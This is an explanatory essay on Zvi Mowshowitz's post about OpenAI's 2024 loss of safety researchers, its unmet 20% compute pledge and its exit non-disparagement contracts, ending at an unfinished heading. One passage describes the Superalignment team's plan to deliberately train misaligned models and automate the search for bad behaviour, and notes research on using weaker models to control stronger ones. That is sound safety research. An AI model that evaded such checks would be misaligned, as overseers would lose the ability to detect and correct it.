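# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: Exodus" and the 2024 departures of OpenAI's safety staff

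## The post and the events it describes

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* is a long blog post about the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It appeared on 20 May 2024, six days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, announced that they were leaving. The same week, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff agree in secret contracts never to criticise it. Mowshowitz sees the resignations, the contracts and an unmet promise of computing power as part of one pattern, and concludes that OpenAI is unlikely to handle the most advanced AI responsibly.

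According to his former teammate Justin Gary in *Think Like A Game Designer*, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, then worked in sports betting and trading, and now writes about AI five times a week. In the podcast episode *Bet on it*, Patrick McKenzie asked how to describe him, and Mowshowitz offered "rogue journalist about AI". He is also a partisan who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, and the post takes that danger as its starting point.

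The post is mostly a digest of what other people wrote. Ten sections collect statements about the departures and reactions to them, five more cover the contracts, and Mowshowitz gives his own assessment near the end. He quotes announcements in full, along with tweets and forum comments (including some from people glad to see the safety staff go) and answers from chatbots, and adds his own judgment every few lines. He did little reporting beyond asking people how common such contracts are. He also wrote quickly. He warns on his blog that corrections after posting are common, and he corrected this post because the first version listed Miles Brundage, who still worked at OpenAI, among the departed.

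"Exodus" is the sixth post in a series on OpenAI's leadership that began with the firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Regular readers had therefore distrusted Altman for six months when they came to it. *OpenAI: Fallout* (2024) followed eight days after "Exodus", and Mowshowitz was still adding to the series in April 2026 with *OpenAI #16*.

### OpenAI and the board crisis of November 2023

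Sutskever, Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in late 2015 as a nonprofit. They believed AI might become the most dangerous invention in history, so the board had a duty to put the safety of humanity ahead of the company's success, according to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). The goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. This required far more money than the nonprofit could raise, so the founders later set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit board's control. A handful of directors could still dismiss the chief executive, even as the business was becoming very valuable.

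On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, helped organise the firing. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered Altman and his colleagues jobs. Sutskever signed the letter too and publicly said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within five days. In March 2024 an inquiry commissioned by the new board found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he regained a board seat.

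Outsiders had little idea at the time why the board had acted. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) noted that "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain, suggesting that Sutskever had come across a frightening breakthrough. Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since given a plainer explanation. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever told the court that he had collected evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", in a document he had earlier said was 52 pages long. He testified that such behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building AGI safely among those goals. Helen Toner, another director who voted to fire Altman, described a pattern with no single cause, involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight.

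Altman rejected this picture under oath, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Sutskever explained his 2023 reversal as an attempt to keep the company from being destroyed. The judge accepted a verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but those claims concerned OpenAI's turn from charity to business, not the board's complaint about Altman.

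Six months before the resignations, Sutskever had tried and failed to remove his boss, which is reason enough for anyone to leave. Mowshowitz grants that "personal fallout" could explain Sutskever's and Leike's exits if they are considered on their own. The later testimony makes personal fallout harder to separate from concern about safety, since part of Sutskever's grievance was that Altman's way of running the company was bad for building AGI safely.

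### What the Superalignment team was for

On 5 July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI had announced a new group under Sutskever and Leike to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), gives the reason for a separate team. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its output, so it works only as long as people can tell good output from bad. They can no longer do this when the system is much smarter than they are. The announcement focused on superintelligence, a level of ability well beyond AGI, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years.

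The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power ("compute") to do the rest of the research. Along the way, the team would use AI systems to help people grade work they couldn't grade alone. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

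All of this takes compute. In what became known as the 20% pledge, OpenAI publicly promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. The research depended on this pledge because the plan was to turn computing power into alignment research, and it would stall without enough of it.

OpenAI also stated that the new work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current products safe. Closing the team would therefore end the one group whose whole job was the safety of AI much smarter than people, but not the company's other safety work. Mowshowitz estimated from an interview with Leike that the group had about 20 people.

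### 13 to 20 May 2024

- Monday 13 May: OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, sound and video and can hold a spoken conversation.
- Tuesday 14 May: Sutskever announced that he was leaving after almost a decade, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Within hours Leike posted two words, "I resigned."
- Thursday 16 May: Leike worked his last day.
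- Friday 17 May: Leike explained himself in a long thread on Twitter, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Vox published Kelsey Piper's report on the exit contracts.
- Saturday 18 May: Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint statement. Separately, Altman apologised for a contract provision on cancelling former employees' equity and wrote that he had not known of it.
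- Monday 20 May: Mowshowitz published "OpenAI: Exodus" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place.

Leike had announced his resignation by the morning of the 15th, when Hetzner wrote about it, though some accounts date it to the 17th. Leike began his thread of the 17th by saying that the previous day had been his last. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running log on LessWrong, also records the resignations first, with "reasons unclear", and the explanation on Friday. For three days, outsiders had only a warm farewell from Sutskever and near-silence from Leike, and many of the reactions in the post date from then.

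OpenAI meanwhile dissolved the Superalignment team. Co-founder John Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities without a dedicated group, and the team's remaining members moved to other research teams.

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as profit participation units (PPUs), share-like stakes in future profits. Equity is vested once the employee has earned it, and the employee normally keeps it after leaving. Cancelling or taking back vested equity is called a clawback. Even vested units were hard to turn into cash, because staff could sell them only in a tender offer, a sale organised by the company. On joining, employees agreed to sign a general release when they left, which ordinarily means a waiver of legal claims against the former employer. The document OpenAI gave them on leaving went much further by adding a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the other party even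 on the basis of public information. It also included a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal stated information, which in this case covered the agreement's own existence. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their units.

### The argument

In a late section titled "How Bad Is All This?", Mowshowitz answers that it is quite bad. His reasoning is as follows.

1. Many of OpenAI's senior safety staff left within a few months, and leaving cost them a great deal.
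2. OpenAI had publicly promised their work a fifth of its computing power and did not deliver it.
3. Exit contracts kept earlier leavers quiet, so outsiders had been wrong to find their silence reassuring.
4. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to handle the creation and release of AGI responsibly.

The evidence does not prove Mowshowitz's conclusion, and he does not claim that it does. He can think of an innocent explanation for most of the individual items. Sutskever, for example, may really have had an exciting project and may have taken Leike with him. But the number of people who left persuades him. He gives more weight to their leaving than to anything they said about it, because leaving required a sacrifice and is therefore stronger evidence. Someone who believes that AI may be the most important technology in history gives up a great deal by leaving a senior post at the company building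 it. This approach is sensible given the contracts in force, since a contract can restrict what people say about a company more easily than it can stop them from leaving.

It is hard to dispute that an outsider can learn very little from the silence of a worried ex-employee who has signed a promise not to criticise the company. Mowshowitz also makes a shakier argument, that the contracts are evidence of the company's character. He says a company that wants lifelong silence from its former staff cares more about its reputation than about the truth, and probably has something to hide. He acknowledges the objection that lawyers tend to make every contract as one-sided as they can, but answers that they don't include terms this extreme unless somebody asks for them.

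Mowshowitz concedes that the departing staff would presumably have broken their NDAs if they had believed OpenAI was about to cause a catastrophe, so their silence is evidence that they did not believe this. This narrows his thesis considerably. He worries instead that a company can become steadily less careful without anyone speaking up, because if even insiders cannot tell how near the dangerous period is, sounding the alarm is never clearly worth a lawsuit and the loss of their savings.

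"OpenAI: Exodus" is, by length, mostly reporting, and much of that consists of quotations that a reader can check: the farewell notes, Leike's thread, the clauses that Piper published, and Altman's apology. Mowshowitz had thinner sourcing for his flat statement that OpenAI did not honour its 20% pledge. The main published support was a TechCrunch report that relied on one person from the team. Better evidence came a day after the post, when half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received anything close to 20%.

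His inferences are harder to spot because he mixes them into his summaries. In the opening paragraphs, he writes that Leike declared that OpenAI had broken its public commitments on compute. Leike's thread, which the post reprints in full, does not mention the pledge; he wrote that his team was "sometimes" struggling for compute. Mowshowitz made the connection himself, though it was reasonable and Fortune's reporting confirmed it. The word "toxic" for the company's culture is also his. He also inferred that Altman's statement that he had not known about the equity provision was untrue, based on how unusual such provisions are and not on any document showing that Altman knew.

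He also makes guesses, which he usually marks as such. He presumes that GPT-4o was one of the "shiny products" Leike mentioned. He worries that Altman was using "power plays to clean house", and he asks, without offering an answer, what OpenAI was so keen to hide. He also expected the affair to make almost no difference to the company's ability to raise money. That guess has held up well, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported that OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion by May 2026.

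Scott Aaronson, a member of the Superalignment team, drew a milder conclusion from the same events in *Openness on OpenAI* (2024). He referred readers to Mowshowitz for "perspective and summary of reporting", but added that in two years at the company he had found his colleagues earnest about safety, though he had mostly met the safety-minded ones. In the comments he attributed the disagreement to different standards. He thought OpenAI came off really well by the ordinary standards of large companies, but that someone who takes AI catastrophe seriously could reasonably hold it to far higher standards and criticise it for falling short. Mowshowitz applies those higher standards throughout his post.

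## What OpenAI's exit contracts said and what became of them

When Mowshowitz published "Exodus", outsiders knew the exit contracts mainly from Kelsey Piper's description and a few clauses she had posted. Two days later, on 22 May 2024, Vox published a second article by Piper, which included key documents from hundreds of leaked pages. Readers could now see how an unremarkable line in the paperwork for new employees led to a promise to stay silent for life.

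### How the contracts worked

A paragraph headed "Release of Claims" in OpenAI's joining papers gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a general release. If they didn't, their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". Piper explained in a thread that Mowshowitz reprints that this meant vested units, because a separate clause returned unvested units to the company, which is normal. Nobody she spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought. Even someone who read it closely would have expected to give up only the right to sue.

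OpenAI gave departing employees a long contract. Besides the ban on criticism and the secrecy clause, it contained an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and broad terms against soliciting and "interference". Piper pointed out that a former employee could break the contract by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was poor. Someone who signed and later broke the agreement could also lose their units, according to the passage of her first article that Futurism quotes.

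OpenAI also pressed leavers to sign quickly. The joining papers allowed 60 days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven. When one leaver asked for another week to study them, a company representative insisted on the seven days. Another leaver wanted two more weeks and received an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". In his follow-up post of 28 May, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone challenged it.

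One former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and sent new papers, under which anyone who didn't sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would have kept his units but been unable to sell them. The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell, and let it reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

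Some invented round numbers show what this meant for a leaver. Suppose a researcher has $1 million in vested units and $200,000 in savings.

- If she signs, she keeps everything and can sell when OpenAI lets her, but she can never criticise the company.
- If she refuses and OpenAI cancels her units, she is left with $200,000 and has lost five-sixths of her wealth.
- If she refuses and OpenAI only bars her from tender offers, she still has $1 million on paper and $200,000 to live on.
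- If she signs and criticises the company anyway, she keeps her units unless OpenAI enforces the agreement. At a one-in-ten chance of that, she stands to lose $100,000 on average, plus legal costs.

She may have a week to decide whether to sign. If she thinks OpenAI is 50% likely to cancel her units, refusing has an expected cost of $500,000, plus any legal fees. In return, she keeps the freedom to say things she may never want to say and that would mostly benefit other people.

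### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, faced this choice when he resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign, although his units made up about 85% of his family's net worth. TIME put their value at about $2 million. Refusing preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from revealing its secrets. A person close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody before him who hadn't signed.

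Kokotajlo later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why others had signed. Some of his friends signed on their last day without reading all the paperwork, in which the warning about equity came first and the ban on criticism a couple of pages later. Those who noticed the ban could tell themselves that OpenAI would never dare to sue, so they might as well sign and criticise the company later. He found that argument powerful himself. He also didn't know whether such terms were standard, and expected only a small news story if he refused.

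He acknowledged that the money mattered less to him than one might assume from the 85% figure. His family was comfortable after his two years at OpenAI, and he thought superintelligence would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, which made extra savings less valuable. Still, he believed at the time that he was giving up the units.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, and Kokotajlo told Patel that refusing to sign had worked out better than he expected. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, probably fared worse. As Kokotajlo understands it, Aschenbrenner had worked there for less than a year and had no vested equity. OpenAI offered to let some equity vest if he signed, and he refused and got nothing. But that was a more ordinary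 offer, because it would have given him something he didn't already have.

### Altman's apology and the signatures

On 18 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He took responsibility for the provision, adding, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." He said the team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

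The statement that OpenAI had never taken back equity is compatible with everything Vox found. Mowshowitz points out that a company doesn't need to take anyone's equity if everyone signs to protect it. OpenAI could also have barred someone from every tender offer and still truthfully said it hadn't taken their equity.

Altman's claim of ignorance is harder to reconcile with the documents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. Yet Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a separation letter stating plainly that leavers had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain" their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the restrictive agreement itself. Altman signed the incorporation documents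 on 10 April 2023, which contained the cancellation clauses and the discretion over sales. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly, but Kwon apologised for the distress and said it was working to fix the problem.

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. That may be right, but his signature shows only that he approved the documents and could have read them. He is responsible for their contents, but he may not have read them closely, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers drafted. His denial also concerned a provision in the exit papers, which other executives had signed.

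The evidence against Kwon and Lightcap is stronger. The letter Kwon signed stated the condition outright, so he could hardly have read it without noticing. Mowshowitz notes in the follow-up post that Lightcap's signature appears on exit papers dated as late as 29 April. By then, according to Kwon's account, the team had probably found the problem. The documents gave Mowshowitz better grounds for doubting Altman than he had when he wrote "Exodus", but they don't establish what Altman knew.

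### Whether such terms were ordinary

Some people thought the outrage was naive. One person quoted in "Exodus" had signed a similar agreement and attributed it to a "Wall Street mentality". Another had found a non-disparagement clause in the offer letter from every company he had worked for. Someone who drafts employment agreements for a living contacted Mowshowitz to argue that OpenAI's conduct was mostly standard, and that people who sign an open-ended promise without consulting a lawyer have themselves to blame. Kokotajlo also accepts that non-disparagement agreements are fairly common.

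But companies usually pay departing employees for their silence, for example with severance, and an employee who turns the money down is no worse off. OpenAI offered people only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Even Mowshowitz's contact thought the seven-day deadline was unacceptable and that it was unfair to stretch a "release of claims" into a secret ban on criticism.

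Piper looked for other companies that did the same and found only one major example, TikTok, though she mentioned an older dispute over something similar at Skype. As Mowshowitz points out, her search can't show how rare the practice is, because people who have signed a secret agreement aren't supposed to talk about it. That secrecy also weakens the stories of people who say they signed one too, since an agreement they can discuss in public is milder than OpenAI's.

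Piper also wrote that the other leading AI companies had no similar policies, which turned out to be only partly true. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees set up, acknowledged that it had routinely included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements. Some agreements were unclear about whether the person leaving could mention those terms. He said that Anthropic had started removing them in June and had never tied them to vested equity. OpenAI may therefore have been the only leading AI company that threatened to take away equity employees had already earned.

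### Why the agreements might not have held up in court

A contract normally requires consideration, meaning that each side must give something in exchange. Piper found that the exit agreement named the departing employee's own vested equity as the consideration. If the employee already owned that equity, OpenAI was giving nothing and the promise of silence might be void. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, noticed that OpenAI's public defence made this problem worse. If employees would have kept their equity anyway, as the company now maintained, those who signed had received nothing in return.

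OpenAI could have argued that departing employees never owned their units unconditionally. The units were technically a share in a partnership's profits, and the joining papers required employees to sign a general release to keep them. Mowshowitz considers this argument and thinks Altman undercut it by calling the units "vested equity, full stop".

The notice was also misleading, because an employee who agreed to a general release in the joining papers had not agreed to a lifelong ban on criticism. A court could well have decided that departing employees owed OpenAI only the ordinary release. Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, adds that courts can refuse to enforce overly broad bans on speech, and that whistleblower rights might also have counted against OpenAI.

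The agreements could still do harm, because a contract can frighten people into silence even if a judge would have thrown it out. To find out that a clause was unenforceable, someone had to risk a lawsuit against a company then worth about $80 billion. Kokotajlo told Patel that he had been more afraid than he needed to be, above all of breaking the law by accident.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI backed down within a week of Piper's first report. On 22 May it told Vox that it was changing its exit papers, and the next day it wrote to former employees. Mowshowitz had listed in "Exodus" the things the company needed to do as a first step towards regaining trust. OpenAI had done most of those things by the end of June.

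| What Mowshowitz asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Replace the release with a standard one, including for people who had already left | Dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and told former staff that it would not enforce the old non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms |
| Return Kokotajlo's vested equity in exchange for a standard release | Promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed anything |
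| Release all current and former staff from non-disparagement | Released former staff, except where the clause was mutual |
| Let people acknowledge that their NDAs exist | Made no explicit promise, though several former employees confirmed publicly that they had received the letter |
| Promise everyone, in writing, the right to sell in all future tender offers | Made no such promise in May; in June gave current and former staff the same sales limit, but kept priority for current staff when there were too many sellers |

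In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Piper later wrote that Sutskever's agreement was mutual, and that those of Anthropic's leaders probably were too. Apart from such cases, she knew of nobody who had signed since 2019 but had not received the letter. The release therefore reached nearly everyone but left out some of the people who had worked most closely with Altman.

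Mowshowitz objected in the follow-up post that OpenAI had only said it did not intend to enforce the old terms, and had not signed new agreements. The objection is fair, although OpenAI would struggle to sue people for speaking after telling them in writing that they were free to do so.

Mowshowitz worried more about tender offers. OpenAI had assured Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". But CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell $10 million. Former staff typically had to wait months longer, and the rules had excluded those who worked for competitors. OpenAI could also buy back people's units at any time for "fair market value", which, according to Mowshowitz,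 was officially zero.

In June OpenAI ended the unequal limits and the exclusion of people at competitors, and promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value. Fortune (2024) reported that the looser rules applied to the sale of employees' shares to SoftBank late that year. In October 2025 more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, some selling as much as $30 million each, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by HODL FM. It isn't clear from these figures whether OpenAI treated its critics like everyone else.

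Anyone who holds OpenAI equity still partly depends on the company. In July 2026 Ho, a former researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his vested OpenAI equity was still locked up. He said it was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was "stressing" about what would happen to it.

### Whistleblower letters, complaints and laws

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and asked for anonymity and protection from reprisals for people who raise concerns. They also accused OpenAI of using hardball tactics to keep workers quiet, including the exit agreements, according to the New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers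 saying?*

In July whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting concerns to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

Kokotajlo told Patel that making it legal to take such concerns to the government would bring some people forward, even without protection from retaliation. Mowshowitz had argued in "Exodus" that the affair showed the need for the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 but signed another, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts to stop employees who work on safety risks from reporting a substantial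 danger of catastrophe. This protection is much narrower than the freedom departing OpenAI staff had signed away, and it would probably not cover a complaint that the company cared too much about products. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would protect people who report security vulnerabilities or violations of the law at AI companies and prevent employers from making staff sign those protections away.

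## What the departures and the silence of former staff can show

Because Mowshowitz rests his case mainly on the departures, it depends on how many people left and why.

### Counting the leavers

The post lists seven safety researchers who had left in the previous six months: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders and Ryan Lowe. Mowshowitz compares that number with the size of the Superalignment team, about 20, and writes that losing seven people "seems like rather a lot".

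The post places only three of the seven people, Sutskever, Leike and Saunders, on Superalignment, so seven in 20, or about a third, is not the team's departure rate. Kokotajlo worked on governance, and the post says of Lowe only that he had worked closely with Leike. OpenAI fired the other two, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, in April, accusing them of leaking confidential information. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, put the team at about 25 people when OpenAI dissolved it, which would make the three about one in eight. The true share could well be higher, since Mowshowitz admits that he had no complete list.

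Mowshowitz had to decide who counted as a safety researcher. He left out Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, but a LessWrong commenter recalled that O'Keefe had been on the same team as Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz included.

Three months later, Kokotajlo gave a better figure. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. The leavers and the total come from the same group, so "nearly half" is a rate, and it is much higher than ordinary turnover would produce. Even at a high turnover of 30% a year, a group of 30 would lose about six people in eight months, and this one lost about 14. The count comes from one former employee who was already a public critic of the company. OpenAI replied to Goldman that it was proud of its record on safety, but did not address the number.

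Those 14 exits were not 14 independent judgments of OpenAI, though. Most of the people Goldman names left after May, when OpenAI had already closed the Superalignment team, and closing a team gives its members a reason to leave whatever they think of the company. That autumn OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which worked on preparing the company and society for AGI. Rosie Campbell, a member of that team, testified in 2026 that she left after it closed because she saw no opening elsewhere in the company for the work she wanted to do, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

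### The chatbots' rankings

Mowshowitz also looked further back than six months. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Advanced, the leading chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to name the ten people, past or present, who had mattered most to OpenAI's work on AGI safety. Eight of the ten on GPT-4o's list had left OpenAI, as had eight on Claude's and seven on Gemini's, including everyone in the top five of each list. He concluded that this was more than coincidence, adapting an old saying to write that "over 70% of the time is enemy action".

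A LessWrong commenter objected that he had given no comparison group, and asked GPT-4o the same question about people who had advanced AI capabilities. In its answer, about 60% of them had left too. The commenter still found the departures alarming but thought selective framing made it too easy to exaggerate them.

Each list has only ten names, so one person changes its departure rate by ten percentage points. GPT-4o's first list had eight leavers and its second had six. If those 20 names were divided at random into two lists of ten, the first would have eight or more leavers about 31% of the time. A gap of that size is therefore no evidence that safety staff leave more often than others.

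The lists also overlap, so the three chatbots' results aren't independent. Together they name 17 people, 12 of whom had left. The question covered everyone who had ever worked at OpenAI, so a high share of departures is unsurprising. If a company's turnover were 15% a year, 73% of the people who joined would have left after eight years. A similar share of OpenAI's founders had left, though they weren't selected for their interest in safety. Fortune (2024) reported that only three of the 11 remained by August 2024. Chatbots also tend to name famous people, and several of those listed became more famous by leaving to start Anthropic. One list includes Altman, which suggests that the chatbots were partly naming well-known people from OpenAI.

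The rankings show that OpenAI had lost most of its best-known safety experts, whatever their reasons for leaving, and that they left in more than one wave. Jeffrey Ladish, whom the post quotes, called Sutskever and Leike the "second gen" of safety leaders to leave.

Five people on the lists still worked at OpenAI in May 2024: Altman, John Schulman, Alec Radford, Miles Brundage and Jeff Wu. By the end of the year only Altman was left.

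- Wu is among the leavers whom Goldman named in August.
- Schulman, who had just taken over Leike's responsibilities, moved to Anthropic that month. In a statement reprinted by Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, he wrote that he was not leaving "due to lack of support for alignment research" and that the company's leaders had been very committed to it.
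- Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, left in October. He said that OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish, according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.
- Radford left in December to do independent research, according to Wikipedia's *Alec Radford*.

Mowshowitz had pointed out that these five lacked obvious "safety branding", which he seemed to think explained why they had stayed. Four of them then left within seven months, at least two for reasons that had little to do with fear that the company was reckless. Their departures are at least as consistent with high turnover among senior researchers in general as with a purge of safety-minded staff.

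### What leaving costs, and what it signals

Mowshowitz treats the resignations as what economists call a costly signal, an act that is informative because it requires giving something up. His argument works to the extent that worried researchers are more likely to leave than contented ones.

The two men OpenAI fired sent no such signal, because they didn't choose to leave. Their dismissal might support Mowshowitz's separate suspicion that Altman was removing opponents, but Mowshowitz concedes that OpenAI may have had to fire them because of leaks.

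How much people gave up by resigning also varied a great deal. Kokotajlo believed that he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Sutskever went on to found a rival company and kept a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. One commenter quoted in the post noted that Sutskever could raise money for anything he liked and would have far more freedom on his own. Leike soon had a job at Anthropic. He and Sutskever mainly gave up influence over the company they thought most likely to build AGI.

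A resignation is hard to interpret because a researcher who thinks her company is reckless has a reason to leave, but also a strong reason to stay if she can still change its course. Leaving suggests that she no longer believes she can. Kokotajlo described the exits as "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected that most of those who left shared his view that OpenAI was unready for AGI, but he couldn't speak for all of them.

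There are several other explanations, and they fit some people better than others.

Fallout from the board crisis explains Sutskever's departure better than it explains the others. Kahn's sources said he never came back to work after Altman's return and played no part in directing the team. His resignation in May 2024 formalized a six-month absence, so outsiders could learn little from it about what OpenAI had been doing that spring. His absence did matter to his colleagues, because no one else had enough standing to win them computing power.

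Sutskever's farewell note mentioned a new project that was "very personally meaningful", which Hetzner took at the time to suggest that he wasn't leaving over safety. The note also expressed confidence in Altman, whom Sutskever had tried to remove six months earlier. He may have changed his mind or been polite, so a warm farewell is poor evidence that someone left happy. The project explains little about the other departures and nothing about that of Leike, who joined a different company.

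OpenAI lost many people who did not work on safety, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and its vice president of consumer product, Peter Deng. Ordinary turnover explains the chatbots' lists well, but it does not easily explain the loss of nearly half the AGI safety staff in eight months.

The safety staff may have left because they lost a power struggle. Mowshowitz thinks a "culture clash or political fight" fits the facts best, and Arthur Breitman, quoted in the post, likewise guessed that priorities had shifted and safety teams were no longer getting staff or chips. This is the most plausible account of the group as a whole, and it is mostly compatible with Mowshowitz's conclusion. He is largely right if the safety researchers lost because the company preferred to spend its resources on products. If they lost because their leader had tried to remove the chief executive,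 their defeat is weaker evidence of OpenAI's view of safety, though it would still have left the company with fewer people working on safety.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepted the bleakest reading of the departures but still called them good news. Ruthenis saw Superalignment as "safety-washing", a way to make OpenAI look careful while it raced ahead. Ruthenis argued that the world lost little when the team closed, because it had never had the power to change the company's direction, and that "it's good that OpenAI loses its pretense".

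Ruthenis is right that a resignation can reveal a danger without adding to it. But to conclude that little was lost, one must also assume that the team's research was worthless. The team had published some work, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, and Mowshowitz expected such methods to be quite useful for the next generation of models.

### Silence under contract

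A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the exit contracts reduce what outsiders can learn from silence.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that OpenAI has serious safety problems, and that anyone leaving would know. If no contract restricts what leavers say, one who has seen serious problems stays silent 30% of the time, and one who has seen none stays silent 90% of the time and otherwise raises some lesser complaint. If one person left each of 100 companies with serious problems and 100 without, 30 leavers from the first group and 90 from the second would stay silent. Only 30 of those 120 silent leavers come from companies with serious problems, so silence lowers the probability of serious problems from 50% to 25%.

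Suppose the contract raises the two rates of silence to 95% and 98%. Then 95 leavers from troubled companies and 98 from sound ones stay silent. The probability that a silent leaver came from a troubled company is 95 out of 193, or 49%, which is almost the same as the 50% probability before taking silence into account.

The mistake grows with the number of people who leave. If ten people leave one company independently and all stay silent, the probability of serious problems is about one in 59,000 under the first set of figures, but 42% under the second. Someone who didn't know about the contracts could have become nearly certain, on very little evidence, that there were no serious problems.

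Discounting the silence only returns you to what you believed before, which in this example was even odds. That is not enough to support Mowshowitz's claim that the practice "forces us to assume the worst". To go beyond even odds, he needs his separate argument that the contracts reflect badly on OpenAI's character.

One case in the post fits Mowshowitz's explanation. He writes that former employees had not made accusations of outright lying, with the exception of Geoffrey Irving, who later reported that he had never signed the non-disparagement agreement.

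A Twitter user called Mason argued that researchers who believed their company was about to destroy humanity would surely break an NDA instead of posting cryptic tweets, so the affair was "a nothingburger". Mowshowitz replies that people who worry about AI are told they aren't really worried unless they wreck their own lives over it, and are called idiots if they do. He also quotes Cate Hall's remark that Mason's statement makes sense only "if you reject the idea of probabilistic beliefs". Someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster several years from now can be gravely worried and still doubt that a lawsuit now would help. Another commenter pointed out that being sued would use up time and money that a researcher could otherwise spend on the problem.

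As Mowshowitz concedes, Mason's argument counts against an imminent catastrophe, but it has little force against the slower decline he fears. Leike also answered part of it the next day by publicly explaining why he had resigned.

### Canaries

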